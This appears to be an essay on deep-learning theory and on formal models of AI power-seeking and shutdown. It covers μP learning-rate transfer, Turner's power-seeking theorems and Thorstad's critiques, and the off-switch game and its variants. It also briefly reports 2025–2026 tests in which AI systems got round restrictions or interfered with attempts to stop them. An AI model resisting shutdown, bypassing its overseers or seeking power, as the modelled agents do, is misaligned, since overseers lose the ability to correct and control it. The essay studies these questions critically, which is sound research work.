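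Theorists face similar choices when they take other quantities to infinity. In a very deep network, they can divide each layer's contribution by the number of layers or by the square root of that number. Simon and colleagues report that these choices lead realistic networks to different solutions, and that nobody yet knows which limit is more important. If theorists make the number of parameters infinite but keep the amount of data fixed, the network can fit the data perfectly, and the model can't reproduce the scaling laws for networks of different sizes.

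Many theorists nonetheless believe that practical networks are best understood as rough, finite versions of infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They say a general benefit from being finite would refute it, if developers could not get that benefit in any other way.

### Tuning a small network to train a large one

The best-known practical use of infinite width concerns the step size η, or learning rate. Training is slow if the learning rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. The best value usually changes with the width of the network, and finding it by trial and error takes a lot of computation when the network is large.

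In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu used the feature-learning limit to derive the Maximal Update Parameterization, or μP, a rule for adjusting the learning rate to a network's width. A year later, Yang and colleagues tuned a network with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger network beat the published results of OpenAI's GPT-3 network of that size, and the tuning took about 7 per cent as much compute as training the larger network. Many developers have since used versions of μP for language models.

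This is strong evidence for the theory, because it led engineers to try something new that worked. But Simon and colleagues say the theory does not fully explain the success. It describes what happens as the width approaches infinity, whereas engineers need the best learning rate to settle at ordinary widths. They cite several studies from 2024 and 2025 which suggest that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best rate.

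Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, found a more serious problem. The rule is meant to ensure that each step changes a layer's output by the same proportion in narrow and wide networks. For a single layer,

relative change in output = alignment ratio × relative change in weights

The alignment ratio measures how closely the change in a layer's weights aligns with its inputs, divided by how closely the weights themselves align with those inputs. At the start of training, the weights are random and almost at right angles to any input, and they get closer to right angles as the layer's width increases. The change in the weights is built from the inputs, so μP assumes that this change aligns well with the inputs at any width. Under these assumptions, the ratio is proportional to the square root of the width. If a layer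 is 16 times as wide, its ratio is four times as large, and μP compensates by making the relative change in the weights a quarter as large.

Kosson and colleagues measured the ratio while training language models with up to about a billion parameters. It depended on width only briefly at the start of training, then fell to about 1 in both narrow and wide networks. From then on, the weights should have changed by the same proportion at every width, so μP's correction would have made the changes in the wider network four times too small.

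Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, prevented this. In the long run, the relative change in the weights is proportional to √(ηκ), where η is the learning rate and κ is the strength of the weight decay. For a network 16 times as wide, μP divides η by 16. If engineers leave κ alone, the relative change falls by a factor of four, as the theory prescribes. If they multiply κ by 16, the relative change stays the same. Earlier studies had found that learning rates transfer well only with the second method, and Kosson and colleagues explain that this is because it cancels the theory's correction for most of training.

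They trace the assumption's failure to the number of examples in each step. A step changes the output for a given example because of both that example and all the others. If the examples are independent, each of the others has about 1/√C times the effect of the example itself, where C is the number of inputs to the layer. These effects partly cancel, so B examples together have about √(B/C) times the effect. This ratio is zero in an infinitely wide network with a fixed B. In the language-model experiments, each step used 1,048,576 tokens, so for a layer with 2,048 inputs, the other tokens would together have about 23 times the effect of the token itself. The assumption holds for a while because early in training the examples all push the weights in similar directions.

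The theory applies only when the width is large compared with the number of tokens in a training step. In practice, a width of 2,048 is hundreds of times smaller than that number, so infinite width is not a harmless idealisation here.

Kosson and colleagues argue that μP helps mainly by keeping the first steps small, which engineers often do deliberately through warm-up, a gradual increase in the learning rate. To test this, they dropped μP and tried different warm-ups. Increasing the learning rate linearly over the first half of training did not transfer well. An extra factor that grew exponentially from 1/16 to 1 did, although it sometimes needed tuning and was less stable at high learning rates. This is good evidence that warm-up accounts for much of μP's benefit, though perhaps not all of it.

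These experiments cover only AdamW, the most common method for updating language models' parameters. Kosson and colleagues suggest that a newer method, Muon, may avoid the problem, because it can keep the alignment of the changes low and steady throughout training. They don't claim to have proved that learning rates transfer because of equal changes in output. Xi Wang and Laurence Aitchison had proposed another explanation. They treat the weights as a running average of recent changes, and argue that the average should cover the same stretch of training in networks of every size. Kosson and colleagues reply that this ignores how later changes depend on earlier ones.

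The theory's prediction was right, but its explanation seems to hold only for the start of training. An engineer who had merely copied a successful recipe wouldn't have a problem, but one who relied on the theory might keep applying its correction throughout training and find that her learning rate didn't transfer.

### Whether such a theory is worth having

Simon and colleagues reply to several objections to their programme. One is that researchers have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades without success. They answer that large networks have worked well only recently, that experiments are now quick and plentiful, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. *Quick Paper Review*, a friendly forum post that does not endorse their main claim, accepts this answer.

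A stronger objection is that the solvable models are too primitive to explain much about large language models. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of one part of training can be useful without a theory of the whole, citing the rules for choosing learning rates. *Quick Paper Review* objects that the field has mostly explained results that experimenters already had, and that engineers have told its author that they don't find the theory useful for language models. It makes an exception for μP, but adds that people could have found such rules by experiment or with a simple model of linear networks. That last point counts in favour of toy models, because if a linear network is enough to derive the rule, then a very unrealistic model has saved engineers a lot of money. In a reply to a comment, the reviewer also says that toy models of superposition have been more productive than all the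 more sophisticated theory.

Other critics say we need a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues think we need both. One commenter on the review argues that the theory of training is now quite sophisticated but explains little about the most advanced systems, which suggests that the important structure is in the data. *Quick Paper Review* answers that data can't be the full explanation, because a rock learns nothing from any amount of it. The two-weight model supports this, because how soon the network learns a pattern depends on the pattern's strength, which comes from the data, but also on the number of layers and the starting weights.

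One objection is that AI systems may work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues reply that the theory is already useful, that human experts will probably work alongside AI for some time, and that overseeing AI systems requires a theory people can follow. The reviewer finds this their weakest answer, mainly because of doubts about how useful the theory is today. But the oversight argument depends on whether the theory will ever cover what overseers need to know, not on its usefulness today.

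### What the loss leaves open

Overseers mostly need to know what a system will do, and a theory of parameters and losses may be too low-level to predict that. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory can't do so alone. They compare it to physics, the study of the mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and the study of a system's behaviour and goals to psychology. *Quick Paper Review* stresses that even a successful theory would leave out a lot, including which algorithm a particular network has learnt.

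A small extension of the two-weight model shows how wide the gap can be. Suppose a network learns to score summaries from two inputs, quality and length, which always rise and fall together in the training data. It has a pair of equal weights for each input, with products p for quality and q for length. Only their sum affects the loss, and

dp/dt = 2p(s − p − q) and dq/dt = 2q(s − p − q)

Both products grow at the same proportional rate, so their ratio stays constant. If the target s is 1, and p and q start at 0.01 and 0.001, they end at about 0.91 and 0.09. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. The sum and the loss each follow the same curve in both cases, so nobody could tell the two networks apart from their results on the training data. But the first network scores summaries almost entirely by quality and the second almost entirely by length, so they would give a long, bad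 summary very different scores.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the same problem affects AI safety in general. Two networks can do equally well in training but work differently inside, and so behave differently in new situations. They conclude that testing alone can't show that a widely used system is safe, and that researchers need to understand how the data shape what a network learns. Nguyen similarly argues that preventing catastrophic harm requires understanding whether a system keeps to its intended objectives outside its training conditions.

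A model of training can help with this in principle. We can use the equations for p and q to work out which network we will get from the starting weights. But we had to assume that quality was one of the inputs. A real network receives only text, so any feature like quality has to form during training. Researchers can't yet predict which features will form, and Simon and colleagues list even the definition of a feature as an open problem.

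Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also discuss a model of how a learner chooses between solutions. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, and it describes an ideal Bayesian learner, one that updates its probabilities correctly as it sees more examples. For each solution, the model adds up

nℓ + c ln n

where n is the number of examples, ℓ is the solution's loss and c measures its complexity. The learner favours the solution with the lower total. Suppose the intended solution is to score summaries by quality, and a simpler one is to score them by length. If the simpler one has a loss 0.01 higher and a complexity 10 lower, the learner prefers it until it has seen about 9,100 examples. Even data that correctly reward quality can therefore favour length for a time.

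This explains how a system could settle on the wrong goal, but doesn't show whether any system has. Gradient descent is not an ideal Bayesian learner, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that it doesn't necessarily find the solutions to which such a learner would assign the highest probability. They report that the theory has still usefully guided experiments on how networks develop. To apply it to the goals of a large system, researchers would have to find the parameters that correspond to each goal and measure their loss and complexity, but nobody yet knows how to find those parameters.

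## Models of agents that seek power or accept shutdown

Nobody can yet inspect a large system to find out which goal it has learnt, so some theorists ask what most possible goals have in common. Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that an agent with almost any goal would do better by staying switched on, keeping its options open and gathering resources. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals converge on the same means. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

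Researchers have built two kinds of toy model of how agents respond to shutdown. One kind is used to prove power-seeking theorems, which are about how many goals would lead an agent to avoid shutdown. The other is the off-switch game, in which the agent's goal gives it a reason to accept shutdown.

### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a finite Markov decision process, with a list of states, a list of actions, and the probability that each action taken in one state leads to another. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy, one that earns at least as much reward as any other. A reward t steps away is worth γ^t times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1.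 As γ approaches 1, only the long-run average reward matters.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or go to a hub, from which it must move to one of three states, A, B or C, and stay there forever. Someone who knew nothing about the agent's goal might give every state an independent random reward from the same distribution. If only the long-run average reward matters, the hub's reward is irrelevant, and the agent goes to whichever of the four final states (shutdown, A, B or C) has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, so going to the hub is optimal three times in four.

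An agent that cares less about the future has less reason to prefer the hub. If rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the hub is optimal with probability 0.5 + 0.25γ. This probability is 0.5 when γ is 0 and the agent cares only about the next state, and 0.725 when γ is 0.9.

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. It starts from any reward function and considers every way of rearranging its rewards among the states, a set that Turner and colleagues call an orbit. If the four final states have rewards of 10, 5, 3 and 0, there are 24 arrangements. The 10 falls on shutdown in 6 of them and on A, B or C in the other 18. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour one choice over another if, in every orbit, at least as many arrangements favour the first choice as the second.

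The theorem requires the larger set of long-run outcomes to contain a copy of the smaller one, not just more options. This means that swapping the labels of some states must turn the smaller set into part of the larger. In the example, swapping "shutdown" with "A" does this. But suppose the hub led only to two gambles, one with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of B, and the other with those chances reversed. No relabelling turns a certain outcome into a gamble, so the condition fails. If the rewards are 10, 9 and 0, shutdown is now optimal in four of the six arrangements, because a gamble between 10 and 0 is worth at most 7. The theorem also requires that the outcomes being compared share no states with the agent's other worthwhile long-run options.

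Under these conditions, most reward functions make it optimal for an agent that maximises its average reward to end up in the larger set. A corollary is that, for any single state in which the agent could stay for ever, most reward functions make it optimal to end up elsewhere. For example, a robot that could idle at the exact centre of a room will usually not end up idling there, though it may pass through. It can't leave shutdown, however, so to end up elsewhere it has to avoid shutdown altogether. Similarly, most reward functions over the screens of the video game *Pac-Man* make it optimal to escape the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

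Turner and colleagues define a state's power as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over a range of reward functions. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the hub has a power of 3/4 and shutdown has a power of 1/2. They show that an action leading to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one of their environments, one action leads to a power of 3/4 and the alternative to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

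### Thorstad's challenges

The theorem is correct, so the dispute is about what follows from it. Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that it gives little support to the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. That fear requires agents to pursue power far enough to cause a catastrophe, which is a much stronger claim than that power would help with many goals. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

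One of Thorstad's five challenges, which he calls premise shifting, is that the theorems prove something other than what the argument needs. He is right about Turner and colleagues, who prove a result about shutdown but only conjecture that agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents would disempower others. Their definition of power is also so broad that, as Thorstad points out, an agent that valued shutdown most could count as seeking power by switching itself off.

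His "wise fool" challenge is that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but simple enough to describe with basic reinforcement learning, the mathematics of learning from rewards. This seems less damaging, because an agent could reach an optimal policy through sophisticated reasoning. The theorems would apply to such an agent as much as to a simple learner, as long as its goal took the form of a reward for each state.

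The designer neutrality challenge is more serious. Developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them, so the share of arrangements that favour shutdown is not the probability that a real system will accept it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad behaviour. That may be true, but the theorem isn't evidence for it. Thorstad adds that the shuffling can't describe the agent's own reasoning, since an agent acts only on the goal it has.

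Thorstad's challenge about amorality uses a similar point. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. If we shuffled the moral values of these four acts, helping would come out best only a quarter of the time, but this gives no reason to doubt that a decent person would help. People who worry about AI would answer that training may not produce a decent agent. To show this, they need evidence about training, not just a count of possible goals.

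Thorstad's remaining objection is that developers might easily remove the threat. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has ten states and the hub still leads to three others. If rewards are random and independent, entering Dreamland is now optimal ten times in thirteen. He argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If real agents would behave like this, developers have a simple way to make them harmless. If they wouldn't, because they value all the dreams about equally, then we can't learn much about shutdown by counting states either.

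It is much more plausible that they wouldn't. An agent with no interest in sheep would value all ten states equally, and if the ten shared a single random reward, Dreamland would be best one time in four, as shutdown was. Likewise, if A, B and C, the states beyond the hub, differed only in the position of a chair, an agent that didn't care about chairs would give them the same reward, and the hub would be optimal half the time instead of three times in four. The fraction depends on how the modeller divides the world into states and on her assumption that the agent values them independently.

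Despite this objection, the theorem still supports a general insight. A system that is switched on can usually affect how far its goal is achieved, and it loses that ability when it is switched off, so an agent has a reason to avoid shutdown whenever it could get more of what it wants by staying on. The theorem does not establish how many real systems meet that condition.

Thorstad makes similar objections to an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. Their agent moves resources between regions of the universe to maximise the total value it assigns to them. Suppose that nothing that happens in one region could change that total by more than 5, but that the agent could use the region's resources to gain 8 elsewhere. The agent will then interfere with the region and take resources from it, by this plan or a better one, which would harm any people living there. But as Thorstad says,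 the designers presumably choose how much the agent values each region, and if they give the human region a high enough value, resources will flow into it.

### How much follows from rationality alone

Dmitri Gallow has looked for conclusions that hold whatever the designers do. According to Thorstad, he finds that even if we assume very little about a rational agent's goals, it will tend to preserve its options, keep its current goals and leave less of the future to chance. Gallow doesn't think this amounts to a tendency to disempower people. Disempowering people could even reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

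Christian Tarsney is somewhat more sympathetic to the original idea. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he argues that it contains some truth but may not help us predict much. One difficulty is that we often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. A laboratory is more useful than a fleet of lorries for curing a disease, but less useful for delivering furniture. The difficulty shrinks as the available power grows, because an agent that controlled nearly everything would have both the laboratory and the lorries. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict the behaviour of agents with a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If he is right, the idea is less informative about systems we can test safely than about those we can't.

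### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal, and they give an example where this matters. An agent can go left, where half of the available actions lead to one final state and half to another, or right, where it can reach three final states. But two of the three on the right each require one particular action out of an astronomical number. An agent that learns by trying things will almost certainly never find them, so in practice it has two options on the left and only one on the right. The cleaning robot that never tries the photograph is in much the same position.

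Alexander Turner, the lead researcher, soon changed his view of the optimality assumption. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argued that training with reward adjusts a network's parameters but doesn't necessarily produce a system that pursues reward. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) cites this argument and proves a more general theorem that doesn't assume optimal behaviour.

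Their theorem applies to any procedure that takes some setting, such as a reward function, and gives the probability of each outcome. Let S be the set of outcomes in which the agent shuts down and T the set in which it stays on. The procedure is n-fold retargetable from S to T if every setting that favours S has n rearrangements that favour T, and no two of these settings share a rearrangement. At least n times as many settings then favour staying on as favour shutdown. In the example with the hub, n is 3.

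Very different procedures satisfy the condition. One takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and steers Pac-Man into the ghost only if the number is 1. A procedure that always steers him into the ghost is not retargetable, because changing its setting has no effect. Training methods can fail to be retargetable for a similar reason. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a learning algorithm called DQN explores so badly that no reward for collecting items gets it out of the first room. Suppose a better algorithm can also reach a sword three rooms away. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values will make it leave to fetch the sword.

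The result is robust. It still held when Turner and Tadepalli replaced the perfect optimiser with random choosers, learners and a procedure with no goal at all, so it doesn't depend on the assumption of optimality. But all these versions still give every setting equal weight, so Thorstad's objection about designers applies to them too. For example, if a taxi can drive to any of a thousand addresses, nearly every setting of its navigation system takes it somewhere other than its depot, but this doesn't help us predict where it will go when the driver has typed in the depot.

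Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. The first claim is plausible, since a method that can teach only one behaviour isn't much use. The second doesn't follow without a further assumption about how well developers control what they train. A retargetable method can produce many dangerous systems, but it also lets developers produce the system they want if they know how to specify it and check that they have got it.

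### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to supply the missing connection to training. They start from cases where a system learns the wrong goal even though its rewards were correct. In the video game *CoinRun*, researchers trained an agent on levels that always had a coin at the far end, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fitted the training equally well. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

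Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these at random. They place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't return to any state it saw in training. The rewards of unseen states don't affect the agent's behaviour in training, so shuffling them gives another reward function in the set. The theorem about retargetable procedures therefore applies.

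For every goal that favours shutdown, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once but the other reward many times, so the new goal favours staying on. If there are n such states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals, which is 90 per cent when n is 9. The discount rate γ must be high enough for the repeated visits to outweigh a single visit on the next step. If the agent can stay in the state once it arrives, γ must be above 0.5 when the state is two steps away and above about 0.82 when it is ten steps away.

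Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions and ask others to investigate how likely these are to hold. One is that no reward is negative. If the agent received a negative reward for every step it kept running, shutdown could easily be its best option. Another is that training picks at random among the goals compatible with it, which is hard to reconcile with what we know about training. For example, in the extended two-weight model, the starting weights determined whether the network scored summaries by quality or by length.

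The most doubtful assumption is that the agent's rewards for new states are unrelated to what it has learnt. Suppose developers train a system to shut down on request in thousands of different situations. In the model, this teaches the system nothing about shutdown in a situation it hasn't seen. Real networks respond to features that new situations share with old ones, although these may be the wrong features, as they were for the *CoinRun* agent. The model therefore shows how a system could behave perfectly in training and still resist shutdown later, but its 90 per cent figure is not a forecast of how often this will happen.

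### An agent with a reason to defer

The power-seeking theorems allow for goals that favour accepting shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has one such goal, that of doing whatever is best for a particular human, but is uncertain what that is. The robot can take an action at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting her decide whether to allow it or switch the robot off.

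Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 8 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to the human and she always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best to defer and leave its off switch enabled.

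Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Her decision gives the robot information about what she wants, and free information can't lower the expected value for an agent that uses it well. The argument holds only if her decision depends on what the action is worth to her. If she decided by tossing a coin, deferring would be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

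This also explains why the robot's uncertainty matters here, although it makes no difference in an ordinary Markov decision process. An agent that can't learn more about its reward function acts as if each uncertain reward were equal to its average. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to modify a fixed goal so that the agent would permit shutdown, but they could at best make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

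### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

which is better than switching off only while e is below 3/7. The more confident the robot is that its action is good, the fewer mistakes it will put up with.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to an unerring human | Robot defers while e is below |
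|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 3/7 (43%) |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2/11 (18%) |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2/101 (2%) |

A robot that was certain would defer only to a human who never got such a decision wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But the robot in the model has less reason to defer as its confidence grows, whether or not that confidence is justified. If its estimate of 0.99 is badly wrong, the robot has almost stopped deferring to the human just when the human's judgement is most valuable.

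Whether the robot defers also depends on which kind of mistake the human makes. Let s be the probability that she stops a good action and m the probability that she misses a bad one. When the action has a 0.9 chance of being good, deferring is worth 9 − 9s − 2m and acting at once is worth 7, so the robot defers while 9s + 2m is less than 2. It will therefore defer to someone who never stops a good action but misses 90 per cent of the bad ones, but not to someone who catches every bad action and also stops a quarter of the good ones. So a robot that defers isn't necessarily under effective supervision.

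Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more specific model of error, in which the human allows an action of value U with probability

1/(1 + e^(−U/β))

where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and β measures how unreliable she is. She rarely makes a serious mistake and often makes trivial ones. They also assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes these assumptions as typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. The choice turns out to depend on only five statistics. This is a valuable check, because it replaces two convenient assumptions with nearly complete generality, and it confirms that the robot's willingness to defer depends on the details of its beliefs and of the human's mistakes.

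### When the human knows less, or the robot doesn't want to learn

The original game also assumes that the human knows what the action is worth to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the robot and the human have different information. Andrew Garber and colleagues find that even a robot that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human will sometimes avoid shutdown in this game.

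A robot may bypass a human even when she reasons perfectly and they want the same thing. Suppose the human sees only a warning light, which comes on for every bad action and for a quarter of the good ones. The robot sometimes has a test result proving that its action is good. Without the result, it puts the chance of a good action at 0.6 and does best to defer. If the light then comes on, the action is probably bad, and the human is right to stop it. With the result, the robot knows that acting at once is worth 10, while deferring is worth only 7.5 because the human will switch it off a quarter of the time. It therefore acts without deferring to her.

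If the robot could show her the test result, it would lose nothing by deferring. But Garber and colleagues found that a limited ability to communicate can make the robot defer less often. Yet more communication never lowers the payoff that the robot and human share, so getting the best results and keeping the robot under supervision can be different aims. This matters in practice because developers most want an off switch for systems that know things their overseers don't.

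In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Sven Neth questions the assumptions about the robot itself and gives two reasons why it might not defer to the human. First, it might not value learning, since the rule that free information never hurts holds for agents that maximise expected value but not for every agent. Second, even a robot that values learning might not be certain that the human's response will reveal what she prefers.

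The original theorem is still true of the robot it describes, but these results show that its conclusion depends on assumptions that will often be false. It still describes a possible mechanism, in which an agent that is unsure what people want, and treats their decisions as evidence about it, has its own reason to leave the switch alone. Designers can aim for this, but it doesn't describe existing systems. Nobody knows how to train a network so that its goal is whatever a person wants, and a chatbot that says it is unsure what its user wants may not be uncertain in the way the game requires.

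Designers who built a robot on the game's principle would be deliberately choosing one of the unusual goals that favour accepting shutdown. Thorstad is therefore right that the rarity of such goals doesn't determine what developers will build. But even this goal stops favouring deference once the robot is confident enough or the human makes enough mistakes.

### Systems that resist shutdown

In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported cases, mostly during tests, in which AI systems got round restrictions or interfered with attempts to stop them. These reports resemble the conclusion of the power-seeking theorems, but inferring the theorems' mechanism from the behaviour would repeat the mistake about Schelling's model and Philadelphia. A system might behave this way because it learned to finish tasks and treated the shutdown as an obstacle, because its instructions conflicted,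 or because it was imitating stories about rebellious machines. Only the first of these is close to the mechanism in the theorems, and even that can be explained without counting possible goals.

In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli explained that training an agent was not yet dangerous because agents couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. In the reported tests, systems took some of these actions, which makes that a much weaker reason for comfort, whatever caused them to do so.

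Experiments that vary the incentive are more informative about the models. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes small networks trained in a simulated world where a "child" can disable the "mother" who supervises it and then collect its own reward without interruption. An optimal child gains by disabling her if the reward for caring for her is less than about 82 per cent of the reward it gets for itself. With the child's own reward set at 6, the networks frequently switched her off in all five training runs of each version labelled "STOP", but almost never did so in the versions labelled "correction". This is some evidence that the incentive can influence trained networks, not only perfect optimisers, and that the form of supervision makes a difference. The experiments provide little evidence of how often such incentives arise elsewhere, because the researchers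 gave the child the option to disable the mother and chose the rewards.

Researchers could run similar tests on larger systems. If a system resists shutdown because it still has something to gain, it should resist less once its task is complete, or when another copy will finish the work. To test retargetability, researchers could train many copies of a system on different rewards that developers might realistically choose, and count how many learn to resist. They could then use this measurement instead of weighting all possible goals equally, which is the assumption that Thorstad's objections weaken most.

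## What an inaccurate model is good for, and how it misleads

A developer can't use the power-seeking theorems to estimate how likely her system is to resist shutdown, but they suggest experiments that might let her estimate it. A model can be useless for one purpose and very good for another, so it can only be judged for a particular purpose.

Philosophers of science call this standard adequacy for purpose, and Wendy Parker is one of its main defenders. A model is adequate for a purpose if its users are very likely to achieve that purpose, given their methods and circumstances. Accuracy often helps but isn't always enough. An exact copy of the summary system would be perfectly accurate, but an engineer couldn't use it to see why quality fell. Both fits of DeepMind's scaling law were good enough to predict Chinchilla's loss, but at most one could correctly predict how much data a much larger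 network needs.

Climate scientists sometimes use a model for one purpose but not for another. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes a recent generation of climate models that, taken together, implied much more warming than decades of earlier research had. Scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but still used them to estimate some other variables.

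The standard is harder to apply when one group makes a model and another uses it. Wallis (2026) raises this problem for models of data, using an example from research on microbes, where the people who use data are often not those who generated them. The same problem could arise if a mathematician proved a theorem about AI to explore an idea and a company later cited it to show that a product was safe.

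### Uses that need little accuracy

Even an unrealistic counterexample refutes a universal claim, as long as the claim covers it. The robot in the off-switch game has a goal and a reason to leave its switch alone, so it refutes the claim that any agent with a goal has a reason to resist being switched off. It doesn't matter that nobody can build that robot, because the claim is about all agents. But the game would not refute the claim that every trained network with a goal resists shutdown, because its robot isn't a trained network.

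People can gain knowledge from a counterexample just by trusting someone who has checked the proof. To understand anything about agents, they also have to see that the robot defers because the human's decision is evidence of what she wants.

Small models can also show whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises. Consider the argument that a perfect optimiser with an imperfect goal would wipe people out, because it would put everything they need to some other use. Suppose a world has 100 units of land, and people survive if at least 20 are farmland. The rest is factories. The designers want the agent to maximise √f + √g, where f is the amount of farmland and g the amount of factory land, but they get the weight on factories wrong and it maximises

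√f + w√g

The best plan by this measure leaves 100/(1 + w²) units of farmland.

| The agent's goal | Farmland | Do people survive? |
|---|---|---|
| w = 1, as intended | 50 | Yes |
| w = 1.5 | 31 | Yes |
| w = 3 | 10 | No |
| Factories only | 0 | No |

When w is 1.5, people survive even though the goal is imperfect and the optimiser is perfect. The argument therefore also needs a premise about the size or kind of error. The shape of the goal matters too, because if the agent valued every unit of land equally instead of taking square roots, a weight of only 1.01 would make it turn all the farms into factories.

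This model helps its user understand the argument better, because she can see how the conclusion depends on the premises. But she can't learn from it what goals real systems have.

Another use is to make a vague concept precise enough to ask clear questions about, and any understanding comes from answering them. Before Turner and colleagues defined power, people could hardly ask whether agents always prefer the action that leads to more of it. With the definition, they could find a case where the action that leads to less power is better for most goals. Nguyen, in his paper on rigour in AI, traces many disputes about whether AI systems are intelligent to the use of one word for performance, behaviour, reasoning and efficiency. He suggests that a separate term for each would make the disagreements more precise. A definition isn't true or false, so it can't be inaccurate in the usual sense,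 but it can be too broad, as Thorstad said of Turner's definition of power.

Finally, a model can suggest an experiment, even if the experiment shows that the model was wrong. The toy model of superposition predicted that loss would fall in proportion to 1/m, which gave Liu and colleagues a specific number to look for in language models. A model used this way helps researchers discover things, but the evidence comes from the experiment. A poor model can still lead researchers to look in the wrong place.

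### The rocket and the Moon

Some omissions make a model useless even for these modest purposes. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) illustrates this with a story about a rocket. Alice has built one and is sure that it will land on the Moon. Bob argues that it will miss, because it is pointing at where the Moon is now, and the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket gets there. They agree to settle the matter with a formal model, but neither knows enough physics to build a realistic one.

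A crude model is enough for Bob's argument. Suppose there is no gravity, the Moon moves sideways in a straight line at 1.02 km per second, and the rocket flies straight towards the Moon's present centre, 384,000 km away. The Moon's radius is about 1,740 km, so the Moon would move out of the way in about 28 minutes. To hit it, the rocket would have to average about 225 km per second. A rocket that took three days would arrive more than 260,000 km from the Moon's centre. The model is wrong in several ways, but the rocket misses by so much that these errors hardly matter.

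A model with a stationary Moon would be useless here, however accurately it described the engine, because Bob's argument depends on the Moon's movement. Kovarik and colleagues point out that a model can also fail less obviously. A model that tracked the Moon's position but not its diameter couldn't be used to tell whether the rocket would hit the Moon. Even a good model of Bob's argument doesn't predict what will happen, since the rocket might explode on the launch pad.

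They apply the same method to the hypothesis that pursuing virtually any goal specification to the extreme will cause human extinction, which they call the weak version of Extinction-level Goodhart's Law. They take no position on whether it is true. The hypothesis is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only the limit of arbitrarily powerful optimisation, which may be unattainable. They give an argument for it and then ask what a model would need to contain to test each step.

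| Step in the argument | Reason for it | What a model must contain |
|---|---|---|
| People will specify their goals imperfectly | Concepts such as happiness and being alive are hard to define in terms of physics | Such concepts must not be basic elements, as they would be if the agent had actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| An imperfect goal gives the agent a reason to disrupt its surroundings | It can modify or dismantle almost anything for resources | An environment in which the agent can modify or dismantle virtually everything |
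| Extreme disruption would cause extinction | People depend on their bodies and their environment | An outcome that represents human extinction |
| Restrictions will by default fail to stop a powerful agent | The world offers many ways round them | At least one such way |

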